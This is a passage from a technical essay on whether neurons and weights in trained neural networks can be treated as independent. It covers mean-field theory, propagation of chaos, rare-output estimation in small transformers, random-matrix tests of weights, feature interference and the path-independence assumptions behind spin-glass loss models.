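which is 256ε at width 256. If the backward weights were an independent copy, the change would average zero, with a typical size of only 16ε in either direction. So someone who assumed independence after the step would predict that, on average, it had no effect. (Feedback alignment can still train a network because later steps bring the forward weights into line with the backward ones.)

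*Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) calculates the corrections that arise when a training step introduces Wᵀ into the forward pass. *Tensor Programs III* gives a general rule for any sequence of multiplications by W and Wᵀ, but states that it makes "no claim about trained weights".

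## Do neurons stay independent during training?

Every training step creates new dependences between weights, and tracking them one at a time soon becomes impractical. In 2018, four groups avoided this by following the distribution of neurons in a wide network instead of the individual weights. The groups were Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*); Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (*Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*); Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach; and Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos. Their approach, mean-field theory, treats neurons as particles that influence one another during training.

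### Neurons as particles

The theory is simplest for a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, whose output is their plain average:

f(x) = (1/m) × [φ(w₁·x) + … + φ(wₘ·x)].

Here wᵢ is the list of weights of neuron i, wᵢ·x is its signal and φ is the activation function. If the neurons also have output weights, we count each one as part of its neuron. Suppose we train the network to reproduce a target y by lowering the mean squared error. Writing out the square gives

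loss = E[y²] − (2/m) × (sum over i of F(wᵢ)) + (1/m²) × (sum over i and j of K(wᵢ, wⱼ)).

F(w) = E[yφ(w·x)] measures how well a neuron's activation matches the target, and K(w, w′) = E[φ(w·x)φ(w′·x)] measures how much two neurons overlap. Both are averages over inputs.

This has the form of an energy, in which F acts like an external field and K like a force between pairs. With very small steps, and a factor of m/2 absorbed into the learning rate, gradient descent moves each neuron according to

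dwᵢ/dt = ∇F(wᵢ) − (average over j of ∇K(wᵢ, wⱼ)).

The first term pulls the neuron toward the target, and the second pushes it away from what the network already represents. Every neuron acts on every other neuron throughout training, with a strength of only 1/m. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to a gas, but molecules in a dilute gas meet rarely and change each other's velocities greatly when they do.

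### The mean-field limit

Let the starting weights be independent draws from a distribution ρ₀. When m is large, the average over the other neurons should be close to an average over the whole distribution. Replacing one with the other gives

dw/dt = ∇F(w) − (average of ∇K(w, w′) over w′ drawn from ρₜ),

where ρₜ is the distribution of neurons at time t. In this equation no neuron responds to any other particular neuron, only to ρₜ, which is the same for all of them and involves no chance. Neurons that start as independent draws from ρ₀ are therefore independent draws from ρₜ at every later time.

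Mei and colleagues prove that a network with finitely many neurons stays close to this limit for a fixed training time, if the activation function is smooth and bounded and training uses each example only once. They identify the result as a case of propagation of chaos, the property that Kac defined for gases.

They also compared the limit with simulations. In one, a network of 800 neurons learned to distinguish two Gaussian clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads. The lengths of the neurons' weight vectors closely followed the predicted distribution throughout training. With a different activation function, training ended at a low or high loss depending on the scale of the starting weights. The equation predicted both outcomes, so the approximation can be accurate even when training fails.

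### A case with an exact solution

Let each neuron have a single weight and no nonlinearity, so that φ(z) = z. The input x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is ax for some number a. Then F(w) = aw and K(w, w′) = ww′, and the equation of motion becomes

dwᵢ/dt = a − (average of all the weights).

All the weights shift by the same amount until their average equals a. If they start as independent draws with variance 1, the covariance of any two after time t is

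Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) = −(1 − e⁻²ᵗ)/m.

Training fixes the sum of the weights, which changes the correlation between any two neurons from 0 to −1/(m − 1), where m is the number of neurons. For 256 neurons, this is about −0.004. Molecules that share a fixed total energy have the same correlation for the same reason.

This correlation vanishes as m grows, so it satisfies Kac's condition, but it still affects the network's output. The average of the 256 trained weights has variance e⁻²ᵗ/256, compared with 1/256 if the weights were independent. It falls to zero during training because the many small negative covariances cancel the variances. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden find a similar effect in more general networks, where the output's random deviations from the limit start at order 1/√m and, under certain conditions, shrink to order 1/m late in training.

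### Why early error bounds grew exponentially

To compare a real network with the limit, mathematicians pair each neuron with an imaginary partner. Both start with the same weights, but the neuron responds to the other neurons in its network while the partner responds to ρₜ. The partners are exactly independent, so the neurons are nearly independent as long as every neuron stays close to its partner.

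Let Δ be the largest gap between a neuron and its partner. Gaps open because a finite sample of neurons differs from ρₜ by about ε = 1/√m. They can then widen, because a displaced neuron moves at a slightly different velocity. If a displacement of size Δ changes the velocity by at most LΔ, then

dΔ/dt ≤ LΔ + ε, and so Δ ≤ (ε/L)(eᴸᵗ − 1).

This step is called Grönwall's inequality. The table shows the width needed to guarantee a gap below 0.1 when L = 1, and the width that would be enough if gaps grew only in proportion to time. The table leaves out constants and the dependence on the number of inputs.

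| Training time t | Width needed, exponential growth | Width needed, linear growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 million | 2,500 |
| 10 | 50 billion | 10,000 |
| 20 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 40,000 |

The bound of Mei and colleagues contains such an exponential factor. They did not expect anyone to remove it in general, because their theorem also covers unstable cases, where tiny differences may grow exponentially. In other cases the bound is too pessimistic, because it assumes that every neuron is always as unstable as possible.

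A wide gap also doesn't prove that neurons have become dependent. Two gases that start out nearly identical soon have completely different molecular paths, yet the molecules about to collide in each gas are still nearly independent.

### Does noise help?

Adding noise can remove the exponential factor. Mei and colleagues studied training in which every neuron receives its own random push at each step, along with a slight pull toward zero. The distribution of neurons then settles into the same equilibrium from any starting point.

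A log-Sobolev inequality guarantees that this happens at a certain speed. For a particle in a fixed landscape, let R be the relative entropy between its current distribution and equilibrium, a measure of how far apart they are. Let I be the rate at which the random motion reduces R. The inequality states that I is at least 2αR for some positive constant α, whatever the current distribution. Then

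dR/dt = −I ≤ −2αR,

so R falls at least as fast as e⁻²ᵅᵗ. In a network, sampling errors keep appearing, but old ones fade, so the total can stay bounded however long training lasts. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, cite a 2022 proof by Taiji Suzuki, Atsushi Nitanda and Denny Wu that gives an error of order 1/m at all times.

However, α can be extremely small. If a barrier of height h separates two valleys in the landscape and the noise has temperature τ, crossing the barrier takes roughly e^(h/τ) time. This is about 22,000 for h/τ = 10 and nearly 500 million for h/τ = 20. Less noise allows a lower final loss but makes crossings rarer. Glasgow and Bruna note that the assumption often replaces an exponentially large width with an exponentially long running time.

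Ordinary training is noisy too, because stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a few random examples. All the neurons use the same examples, so they all receive the same noise. Suppose that in the exactly solvable case the targets contain random errors of variance 1 and each step uses one example with learning rate η. The average weight then keeps fluctuating with a variance of about η/2. All the neurons share this fluctuation, so it adds the same amount to the covariance of every pair. For η = 0.01 this is about 0.005, which slightly outweighs the −0.004 for 256 neurons and does not shrink in wider networks.

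The general results agree with this. For a network of m neurons, the error bound of Mei and colleagues depends on the larger of 1/m and the step size, so widening the network stops improving the bound once 1/m falls below the step size. According to Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, the number of examples per step has to grow as m² for the final error to shrink as 1/m. For 256 neurons, that is about 65,000 examples, up to a constant factor.

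Burbury's argument that outside disturbances restore independence therefore applies only to noise added to each neuron separately. Noise from ordinary training creates correlations between neurons, which stay small only if the steps are small or the batches are large.

### Beyond logarithmic time

Without noise, the exponential bounds were useful only for short training times. For a network with d inputs, eᴸᵗ is no larger than a fixed power of d if t is at most a constant multiple of log d. Many tasks take longer, because in high dimensions a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the direction a neuron has to learn.

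Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, replaced the worst-case estimate with an equation for each neuron's gap:

dΔᵢ/dt = DᵢΔᵢ − (average over j of HᵢⱼΔⱼ) + sampling error + smaller terms.

Dᵢ describes how displacing neuron i changes its velocity, which can widen the gap. H describes how the network reacts to the displacements. If they change its output, the resulting error pushes the neurons back.

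One of their examples is a target that depends on a single direction w*. Let α now be the overlap between a neuron's direction and w*, which is typically about 1/√d at the start. If the lowest-order nonconstant term in the target's Hermite expansion has order k (the target's information exponent), α initially grows at a rate of about αᵏ⁻¹. A small difference δ in α grows at the rate (k − 1)αᵏ⁻²δ, so δ grows in proportion to αᵏ⁻¹.

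For d = 100 and k = 4, α starts near 0.1. If we apply the simplified equation all the way to α = 1, α takes about 50 units of time to get there, and δ grows by a factor of 1,000. Grönwall's inequality, using the highest growth rate throughout, gives an upper bound of more than 10⁶⁴ on this factor. The true factor is much smaller because the neuron spends most of its time near the start, where both α and δ grow slowly.

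Glasgow and colleagues show that a displaced neuron has little effect on most of the others, since they point in many different directions and approach w* at different times. This rules out exponential growth in which one neuron widens a gap and transfers it to a second, which then widens it further.

They prove that a number of neurons that grows as a power of d is enough for the whole time it takes to learn the target. But the theorem requires at least d¹³ᵏ neurons for k ≥ 4, which is 10⁵² even for 10 inputs and k = 4. It shows that the width need not grow exponentially with training time, but it isn't a useful guide to how wide a network should be.

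Simulations by Glasgow and colleagues suggest that much smaller networks suffice. They compared narrow networks with a much wider one that contained the same starting neurons. In every task, including some that violated the theorem's assumptions, the squared difference between outputs eventually fell at least as fast as 1/m. They were looking for a task in which propagation of chaos fails and did not find one.

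They do describe how it could fail if the weights can grow without limit, which their theorem prevents by keeping every weight vector at length 1. If d = 10,000 and k = 4, a typical starting overlap is 0.01. An infinitely wide network also contains neurons that start with an overlap of 0.1, which make up a share of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. With certain activation functions, these neurons could grow until they dominate the output, so the infinite network would learn the target in about 100 units of time. A real network contains no such neurons and would need about 10,000 units.

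### When the loss falls quickly enough

Glasgow and Bruna obtained a bound that holds for all training times and doesn't require added noise. It relies on gaps widening more slowly as the network improves. The force on a neuron comes from the network's remaining error, so when that error is small, displacing the neuron changes the force very little. Specifically, Dᵢ is at most a constant times √Lₜ, where Lₜ is the infinite network's loss at time t minus the lowest loss any function could achieve. Over the whole of training, gaps can therefore widen by a factor of at most e^(CS), where C is a constant and S is the integral of √Lₜ over time.

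If Lₜ falls as (1 + t)⁻ᶜ, S equals 2/(c − 2) for c greater than 2 and is infinite otherwise. The theorem bounds the squared difference between the outputs of the finite and infinite networks, averaged over inputs. Apart from logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with S, the bound is

(d/m)^(min(c, 6)/6).

| Decay exponent c of the loss | S | Bound on the squared difference | Extra width for a bound 100 times smaller |
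|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | (d/m)^(1/2) | 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 | (d/m)^(2/3) | 1,000 times |
| 6 | 0.5 | d/m | 100 times |

At exactly c = 2 a weaker bound holds, and for slower decay the question is open. This restriction is serious because, as Glasgow and Bruna acknowledge, the loss falls more slowly than t⁻² in many practical tasks. In their experiments with artificial targets, the integral levelled off in most cases, but not for the least smooth target with two inputs.

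The bound also applies only to the network's output. Even if gaps stop multiplying, sampling errors can accumulate in proportion to t/√m. The proof therefore tracks the gaps only until a time of order m^(1/6), and measures them by their effect on the output. After that, gradient descent does not raise the loss, so the finite and infinite networks both stay close to the target and therefore to each other.

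The theorem therefore shows that the outputs agree at late times, but not that the neurons are still independent. Glasgow and Bruna call this weak propagation of chaos. They suspect that the strong kind may be unattainable in many cases, because some displacements hardly affect the output, so training barely corrects them. For example, suppose a displacement X follows dX/dt = −λX + e, with λ and e both equal to 0.0001. It grows to nearly 1 over tens of thousands of units of time, but adds only λX², or about 0.0001, to the squared output error.

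### Independent neurons that fire together

Neurons with independent weights can still have strongly correlated activations. Drawing neurons independently from ρₜ makes their activations on a fixed input independent over the random draw of weights, but it doesn't make them independent across inputs once the weights are fixed.

Suppose all the neurons have learned the same direction w*. Mei and colleagues give conditions under which neurons that come close enough to a single point all converge to it. The distribution ρₜ then consists of that point, and draws from it are independent because they are constant. But every neuron has the same signal w*·x, so the activations are identical on every input. For ReLUs with standard Gaussian signals, the average of 256 such activations has variance 0.341 over inputs. If the activations were independent over inputs, the variance would be 0.0013.

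The same can happen when the weights remain random. In the single-direction task of Glasgow and colleagues, the activation function is even (φ(−z) = φ(z)), so a neuron can learn either w* or −w*. Roughly half the neurons end up near each, depending on where they start. Their final directions are like independent coin tosses with mean zero, but the neurons still all activate together.

These are extreme cases, but some correlation is unavoidable in a network whose output is a plain average. Over random inputs, the variance of the output is

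Var(f) = (1/m) × (average variance of one neuron) + (1 − 1/m) × (average covariance of two neurons),

where each neuron's activation includes its output weight, if it has one. If the covariances averaged zero, the variance would shrink as 1/m and a wide network would give almost the same output for every input. In the mean-field limit, the average covariance is exactly the variance of the function the network has learned. To assume that activations are uncorrelated over inputs is therefore to assume that the network has learned nothing but a constant.

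This conclusion depends on dividing the output by m. If we divide the sum by √m instead, uncorrelated neurons can produce an output that varies. But that scaling is usually studied in the neural tangent kernel limit, an infinite-width limit in which the neurons do not learn new features.

### Depth, attention and shared weights

Persistence carries over to networks with one hidden layer better than the other justifications for assuming independence in gases. Loschmidt's reversal objection doesn't apply there, because gradient descent has no velocities to reverse and running it backwards would raise the loss.

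Extending the argument to deeper networks is harder. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden state that their results cover deep networks of fixed depth when the final layer becomes wide, but in their construction each neuron in that layer has its own separate earlier layers. Each particle is therefore a small network that shares no weights with the others, and the neurons inside it need not be independent.

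In an ordinary deep network, all the neurons in a layer take input from the same neurons in the layer below, and each weight between two hidden layers belongs to a pair of neurons, so we can no longer treat a neuron and its weights as a separate particle. *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2019), by Phan-Minh Nguyen, proposed a limit for such networks, and Nguyen and Huy Tuan Pham later developed a rigorous framework for it. *A Functional-Space Mean-Field Theory of Partially-Trained Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) covers an intermediate case between networks with one hidden layer and deep networks.

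Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention to combine information from different tokens, the pieces of text in the input. Glasgow and Bruna mention work on propagation of chaos in deep transformers, but that work treats the tokens' internal representations, rather than neurons, as the particles. Independence between tokens would not make neurons independent, and the words of a real text are not independent draws. Glasgow and Bruna leave open whether their own method extends to transformers or residual networks.

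Shared weights also change what can count as a particle. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image, so neurons that use the same filter have identical weights throughout training, however wide the network is. At most, different filters could behave like independent draws.

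## What do measurements on trained networks show?

Most of the theorems about training apply to networks with one wide hidden layer. For other trained networks, we have to rely on experiments. The smallest test cases are in ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights.

### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Such a network reads one number x at a time and updates its hidden activations h according to

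h(new) = ReLU(A h(old) + b x),

where the weights in A and b stay the same at every step. After the last number, another matrix turns h into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. ARC tried to deduce from the weights how often this answer is right when the numbers are independent standard Gaussians.

If the answer were independent of the sequence, a network that chooses among ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. The table compares this crude estimate with the network's true accuracy, and it compares ARC's best estimates with sampling.

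| Numbers in sequence | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy if answer and sequence were independent | True accuracy | ARC's best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 50% | 99.99% | far cheaper than sampling |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 33% | 98.5% | about as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 10% | 95.3% | none that competes with sampling |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. On each wedge, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. The network is right whenever this has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. On four of the wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network is right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, and there the coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the boundary between the network's two answers is tilted from that line by about 1/4,096 of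 a radian on each side of the origin. The network is wrong in the two slivers between the boundary and the line. Together they span about 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, or about 1 input in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also measures the surprise of these facts in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. The signs and sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits, the comparisons on the first four wedges 4 bits, and the near-equality of the coefficients on the other two about 22 bits. If the checks were independent coin tosses, the weights would pass them all about once in a trillion tries.

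Even with three numbers and 32 weights, checking every region separately would be wasteful. ARC used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to reduce the number of checks.

With ten numbers, there are far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable function and found several that track maxima. Let M be the largest of the numbers so far, or zero if they are all negative. The activations of neurons 2 and 4 add up to approximately M. When the next number x arrives, neuron 4 receives x − M and neuron 7 receives M − x.

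These two signals have a correlation of −1, so the two neurons are never on together. At the tenth number, neuron 4 is on in the roughly 10 percent of sequences where x is a new positive maximum, and neuron 7 is on in the other 90 percent. If they were independent, both would be on in about 9 percent of sequences. The network needs this dependence to compare x with M.

ARC could describe 5 of the 16 neurons in this way, but most of the other 11 have denser connections. The researchers also used the same idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that is right 99 percent of the time. They could not turn their partial understanding into a competitive estimate for the trained network, and they say doing so would be a major breakthrough. In June 2026, ARC still described such estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

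The difficulty may not come only from training. Recurrent networks reuse their weights at every step, and ARC expects them to be much harder than multilayer perceptrons even when the weights are random (*Competing with sampling*, 2025).

### Training only the last layer

*Competing with sampling* also describes work on a network that does not reuse its weights. It has one very wide hidden layer with random weights, and training changes only the output weights. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even here. The method drops high-order cumulants because they are small in random networks, but some choices of output weights can make them the largest.

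For example, suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and training produces a quantity y equal to their product. Any three of these four quantities are independent, so every cumulant involving two or three different quantities is zero. The average of x₁x₂x₃y is 1, but it would be 0 if all four were independent. A method that tracked relations only among pairs and triples would miss this dependence.

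ARC's alternative is to give the estimator extra information about the network, which a second algorithm would collect during training. The researchers believed they could collect this information efficiently but had only partly solved the problem of calculating the output from it. They reported no measurements. In May 2026, ARC wrote that its methods for random networks would need similar information to identify which higher-order terms matter in a trained network.

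Simpler approximations work for some trained networks. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues (2022) used cumulants instead of individual images to train small models for tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. Their implementation kept only means and covariances, separately for each class of image. Separating the classes probably helps, because two neurons that both respond to the digit 7 can be strongly correlated over all images but much less correlated over images of 7s.

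### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton studied three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They gave the models eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings or unrelated English words, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice.

The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 tokens per case with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

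The simplest method treats the gap between the target token's score and the highest score as Gaussian. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) said that the team had first modelled the scores as Gaussian, but that a Gaussian that fitted the bulk of them did not capture the tails.

The second method splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them across runs. One part lies along the direction in which the smallest change, measured in standard deviations, makes the model choose the target token, and the other part is everything else. Recombining 65,000 runs gives 4.3 billion combinations.

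Recombining helps more when the two parts contribute more evenly to the rare output. For Gaussian parts that contribute equally, an output of probability p requires about 1/√p runs, so 10,000 runs are enough for an output that occurs once in 100 million. If one part contributes everything, recombining is no better than plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton compared both methods with importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target token and then weights each one by how likely it was in the original text. One version changes the token probabilities at each position but keeps the positions independent. The other also allows dependence between positions.

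The table gives the typical factor by which each method was wrong, calculated from the published average squared errors of the logarithm. The first row represents plain sampling, which almost never finds tokens this rare within the budget, so the best one can do is guess the same probability for all of them.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
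| Gaussian gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombining two parts | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, dependent positions | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Assuming independence therefore does better than guessing or using a Gaussian, but worse than searching for examples. Its accuracy varies with the text. In the four-layer model, recombining was off by a factor of about 6 on random English words, compared with 10 for guessing. On strings of capitalized names from computer code, it was off by a factor of 14, hardly better than the factor of 16 for guessing.

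These figures somewhat overstate how well all the methods would work in practice, where the true probabilities are unknown. Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates with a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew, which removes some systematic bias.

When Wu and Hilton ran the recombination method with many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling. An uneven split between the parts would stop mattering with enough samples, so they attribute the remaining error to "a poor independence assumption".

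Importance sampling can also assume independence, but only to decide where to search. Because it reweights the inputs it finds, wrongly assuming that positions are independent makes the search less efficient but doesn't bias the result. The version with independent positions was the best method for the one-layer model but not for the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

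### Wrong in which direction?

Even if two parts are uncorrelated, the independence estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose each part equals +1 on one input in 1,000, −1 on another input in 1,000, and 0 on the rest, and the rare output occurs when both parts equal +1. If the parts were independent, the probability of this output would be one in a million.

If the parts are never nonzero on the same input, they are uncorrelated and the output never occurs. They are also uncorrelated if they are always nonzero on the same inputs with independent signs, but then the output occurs 500 times in a million.

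In the language models, the estimates were mostly too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the test on the same models without the corrective curve and found that the recombination method's overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens. The paper introduces a method that reaches a rare output in stages, drawing new activations at each stage from a distribution fitted to the real ones. For example, an event with probability one in a million can be split into six steps that each succeed one time in ten.

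For all three models, this method had a lower average squared error of the logarithm than recombining. It still treats the coordinates of the activations as independent after a change of basis that removes their correlations, but it fits each coordinate with a distribution that has heavier tails than a Gaussian. In tuning runs, the loss was typically about five times higher with Gaussian coordinates. A large share of the error in such estimates can therefore come from assuming the wrong distribution for individual coordinates, rather than from dependence between them.

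Which method is preferable also depends on whether underestimates are worse than overestimates. When the researchers penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombining did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The rarest cases are hard to judge because a token with probability one in a billion appears only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, so the reference estimate is itself uncertain by nearly 50 percent.

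### Weight matrices that look random

Researchers can also test whether trained weights still look like independent draws. A common test uses the singular values of a weight matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. If an n × n matrix has independent entries with mean zero and variance 1/n, its singular values follow a known distribution between 0 and 2 when n is large. Values above 2 are a sign of structure.

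Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney popularized this approach in a series of papers beginning in 2018. In smaller and older networks, they found a random-looking bulk with a few large outliers. In many large modern networks, they found no clear boundary between the two, and the distribution had a long tail that they described with a power law. They took this as a sign of strong correlations between the weights.

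Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, also examined the singular vectors, the directions that belong to the singular values. The entries of a random direction in a large space are approximately Gaussian. They could not reject the hypothesis of randomness for most of the singular vectors in their trained networks, and only those with the largest singular values deviated from it. They also found that the large singular values do not, in general, follow a power law.

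Training may leave most of a weight matrix independent and store what the network learns in a few directions. *Asymptotic behavior of eigenvalues of large rank perturbations of large random matrices* (Afanasiev, Berlyand and Kiyashko, 2025) similarly describes trained weights as a random matrix R plus a highly correlated matrix S. This description is the basis of a method for pruning networks, which means removing the parts that contribute little.

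However, a bulk that looks random can still contain learned structure. Let S be the simplest such structure, which maps one direction v to another direction u and multiplies its length by s. By a standard result about large random matrices, adding S to R produces an outlier only if s is greater than 1. The outlier then appears at s + 1/s, which is 2.5 for s = 2. If s is 0.8, the singular values look the same as if S were absent.

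For an input of length 1 along v, the random part contributes about 1/√n to the output along u, or 0.06 at width 256, while the hidden structure contributes 0.8. A neuron in the next layer that reads the direction u would receive a signal about 13 times larger than independent weights would produce.

Experimental results are mixed on whether the bulk matters. In 2023, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow trained networks on partly wrong labels, then removed the small singular values and reduced the large ones. After this, the networks made fewer mistakes on new examples, as expected if the bulk were mostly noise.

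Their later work on transformers, *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025), found departures from randomness among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. Zeroing the values that departed from the random pattern harmed the models' predictions far more than zeroing values from the bulk. This supports treating the bulk as less important, but it does not support the common practice of discarding the smallest values. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) examines thresholds from random matrix theory for deciding which values to discard.

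Each of these tests uses only one matrix at a time, so none would detect the echo that arises when one layer's weights are the transpose of another's. The tests also don't use the data, so they cannot show whether the weights are independent of the activations they multiply.

### Interference between features

Another kind of apparent noise comes from features that share neurons. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in Hebrew. Networks seem to represent many more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. These directions cannot all be perpendicular, so each feature slightly activates others. Olah, Turner and Conerly, of the AI company Anthropic, studied the resulting connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), a note they call very preliminary.

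Their simplest network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Ideally, WᵀW would connect each feature only to itself. Its off-diagonal entries are interference weights. If W were random, these weights would act as noise, as in the echo calculation, so we can ask how much training changes this.

Training can rearrange the interference between features but cannot make it much smaller. A hundred random directions in 20 dimensions have overlaps of typical size 1/√20, or about 0.22. If all the features keep length 1, no arrangement can bring the typical size below about 0.20.

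Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random seeds and compared their weights. When they stopped training early, the interference weights in one network were independent of those in the other, while the weights that connect each feature to itself were clearly positive in both. With longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still did not match across the two networks.

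This comparison concerns the average over random seeds, so it does not establish that interference cancels over inputs in a single network. In some fully trained networks, interference clearly does not cancel. For one setting of how often features occur, the feature directions form regular pentagons, with five features in each two-dimensional plane. Each feature overlaps with two others in its plane by 0.31 and with the remaining two by −0.81. These four interference weights add up to −1 for every feature, whereas with independent random directions they would add up to zero on average. Negative interference does less harm in this network because the ReLU turns negative results into zero.

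Correlated features create a different pattern. Olah and colleagues built two sets of 100 features, only one of which could be active at a time. After training, features in the same set excited one another on average and inhibited those in the other set. Removing this shared pattern made the network perform worse, so part of what looks like interference helps the network.

In an earlier study of a small language model, Anthropic researchers found that a feature for base64 text (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) had meaningful weights that overlapped in size with weights that looked like interference. Discarding small weights is therefore not enough to separate the two kinds.

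### The errors of sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for features. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few feature directions. The sum never matches the original exactly. If the error were random noise, replacing the original activations with the sum should do about as much damage to the model's output as a random change of the same size.

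In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random changes of equal length, depending on the layer.

Later that year, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the comparison with random changes that better matched the statistics of real activations. Compared with these changes, the errors no longer looked unusually harmful. Gurnee's result therefore depends partly on his choice of random changes, which were equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model is also more sensitive to changes in some directions.

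But the errors are not independent of the activations. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activations, and more than 90 percent of the variation in its size. So an error can be largely predictable even when it does no more damage than suitably chosen noise.

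### A trillion paths

The most ambitious use of independence for trained networks was a 2015 theory by Anna Choromanska and colleagues, in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*. It tried to explain why gradient descent rarely gets stuck at a bad solution. The output of a ReLU network without bias terms is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes

(its input) × (the product of its weights) × (1 if all its neurons are on, otherwise 0).

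Choromanska and colleagues assumed that different paths have independent inputs and that whether a path is on does not depend on the input. With some further assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of magnetic materials called spin glasses. Results about spin glasses imply that in large networks, nearly all local minima (points where no small change to the weights lowers the loss) have a loss close to the lowest possible.

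The number of paths shows how strong these assumptions are. A network with 256 inputs and four hidden layers of 256 neurons has 256⁵ paths, about 1.1 trillion, but only 1,024 hidden neurons and about 262,000 weights. Even if each neuron were independently on half the time, the paths would not be independent. A path through four neurons is on with probability 1/16. Given that it is on, a second path that shares three of its neurons is on with probability 1/2.

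Assuming that paths are independent gives the right average fraction of active paths, one in 16. But it predicts that the number of active paths varies by only about 0.0004 percent from one input to the next. If the neurons are independent instead, the number varies by about 12.5 percent, over 30,000 times as much, because a single neuron switches billions of paths on or off together.

Choromanska and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on images of handwritten digits. As their theory predicts, the final losses varied less from run to run in larger networks. This is weak evidence for the assumptions, because mean-field theory, which does not treat paths as independent, also predicts that the training of wide networks depends little on the random start. In a separate paper that year, Choromanska, Yann LeCun and Gérard Ben Arous called some of the assumptions possibly unrealistic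 and posed removing them as an open problem.

Later models of the loss need weaker assumptions. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) makes more general assumptions about the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves around a given set of weights. It derives formulas for the matrix's outlying eigenvalues, which correspond to directions of unusually strong curvature. The formulas agreed well with measurements on some large trained networks, even though the model does not describe the individual paths through the network.

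## Is a trained network typical of any class of networks?

Physicists apply Boltzmann's equation to a gas without first measuring the correlations in it. Many defend this practice by appealing to typicality. They argue that if nearly every state the gas could be in behaves as the equation predicts, then the behavior of a particular gas needs no further explanation. A similar argument would let us assume independence in a newly trained network without testing for it, but we would first have to find a class of networks that the trained one is typical of.

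### Most states of a gas

A microstate of a gas specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate is the set of all microstates with the same number of molecules in each small region and range of velocities. Goldstein's *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* (2001) uses the enormous differences in size between macrostates to explain why a gas reaches equilibrium. Letting N molecules spread from the left half of a box into the whole box multiplies the volume of possible microstates by 2ᴺ, which for 10²⁰ molecules is a number with about 3 × 10¹⁹ digits. Almost all microstates with a given energy therefore belong to the equilibrium macrostate. Goldstein concludes that a gas could fail to reach equilibrium only if its mechanics or its starting state were "ridiculously special".

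Goldstein's argument is about entropy, but the same kind of counting applies to Boltzmann's collision assumption. Suppose all we know about a dilute gas is how many molecules have each velocity. If the collision cylinders contain an average of a million molecules of velocity v₂ across all possible arrangements, the actual number is within 1 percent of that in all but about one in 10²³ arrangements. At any one moment, then, nearly every microstate in the macrostate satisfies the assumption.

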